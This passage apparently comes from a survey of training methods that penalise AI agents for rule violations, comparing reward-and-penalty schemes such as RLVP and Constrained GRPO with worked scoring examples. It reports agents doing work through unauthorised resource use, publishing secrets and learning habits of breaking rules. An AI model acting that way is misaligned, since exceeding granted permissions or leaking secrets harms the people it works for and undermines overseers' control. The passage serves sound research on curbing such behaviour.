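| Work done when extra use was allowed | 0.834 | 0.999 | 0.965 |

Under the limit, the penalty reduced work by about a quarter, but some of the lost work had depended on unauthorised use. The last row gives a fairer estimate of the loss, because the agent had permission for extra use and the penalty reduced its work by only about 3%. All three versions met the minimum goal in every attempt. Each percentage comes from 48 attempts with one small model, so the exact reductions could differ elsewhere.

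The penalty's effect also transferred to some longer tasks in which the rules changed partway through. In one set of 32, both agents did all the required work, but safe completion was 89.1% for the agent trained with the penalty and 53.1% for the one trained without it. Shen also tried adding the penalty after an agent had already learned to break the rules. This only partly reversed the habit, so it seems better to include the penalty from the start.

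*RLVP* (Li and Shi, 2026) penalises the forbidden action instead of the whole run. It keeps the ordinary reward for completing the task and adds rewards for certain good steps, such as checking a precondition. On TerminalBench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, violations fell from 3.71 per run to 0.66. Task success was 9.7% with the penalty and 12.2% without it, a difference well within the variation between training runs.

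That result is weak evidence of how much the penalty would hurt a capable agent's performance, because the model rarely completed a task with or without it. The agent took about three times as many productive actions with the penalty, so it hadn't simply stopped acting. When Li and Shi removed the task reward and kept only the penalty, success fell to zero in every training run, because the easiest way to avoid a forbidden action is to do nothing.

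How the reward and penalty are combined also matters. Suppose four of eight runs succeed and get 1, three fail harmlessly and get 0, and one fails after publishing a secret and gets −10. GRPO's scores are then 0.50 for each success, 0.21 for each harmless failure and −2.62 for the run that published the secret. The large penalty gives harmless failures a positive score and leaves little difference between them and successes.

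*Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) avoids this by standardising the reward and the violations separately before combining them. With equal weights, the scores become 1.38 for a success, −0.62 for a harmless failure and −3.65 for the run that published. Training adjusts the weight on violations automatically. *SafeDojo* (2026) applies a similar method to robot policies. It raises the weight when the average safety cost exceeds a chosen limit and lowers it otherwise.

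For supervised fine-tuning, *Policy-Verified Self-Training* (2026) keeps only successful runs without violations. It picks up to eight of these per task at random, so it doesn't favour short runs over careful ones. It would discard all of a run like OpenAI's, including the discovery.

A limit on average cost works poorly for irreversible actions. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) reports that SafeVLA, a constrained method, reduced safety costs for robots while maintaining task success, but warns that limits on expected cost don't guarantee that any particular run is safe. For example, if publishing a secret has a cost of 1 and the limit is an average of 0.01 per run, an agent that publishes a secret in one run out of a hundred stays within the limit.
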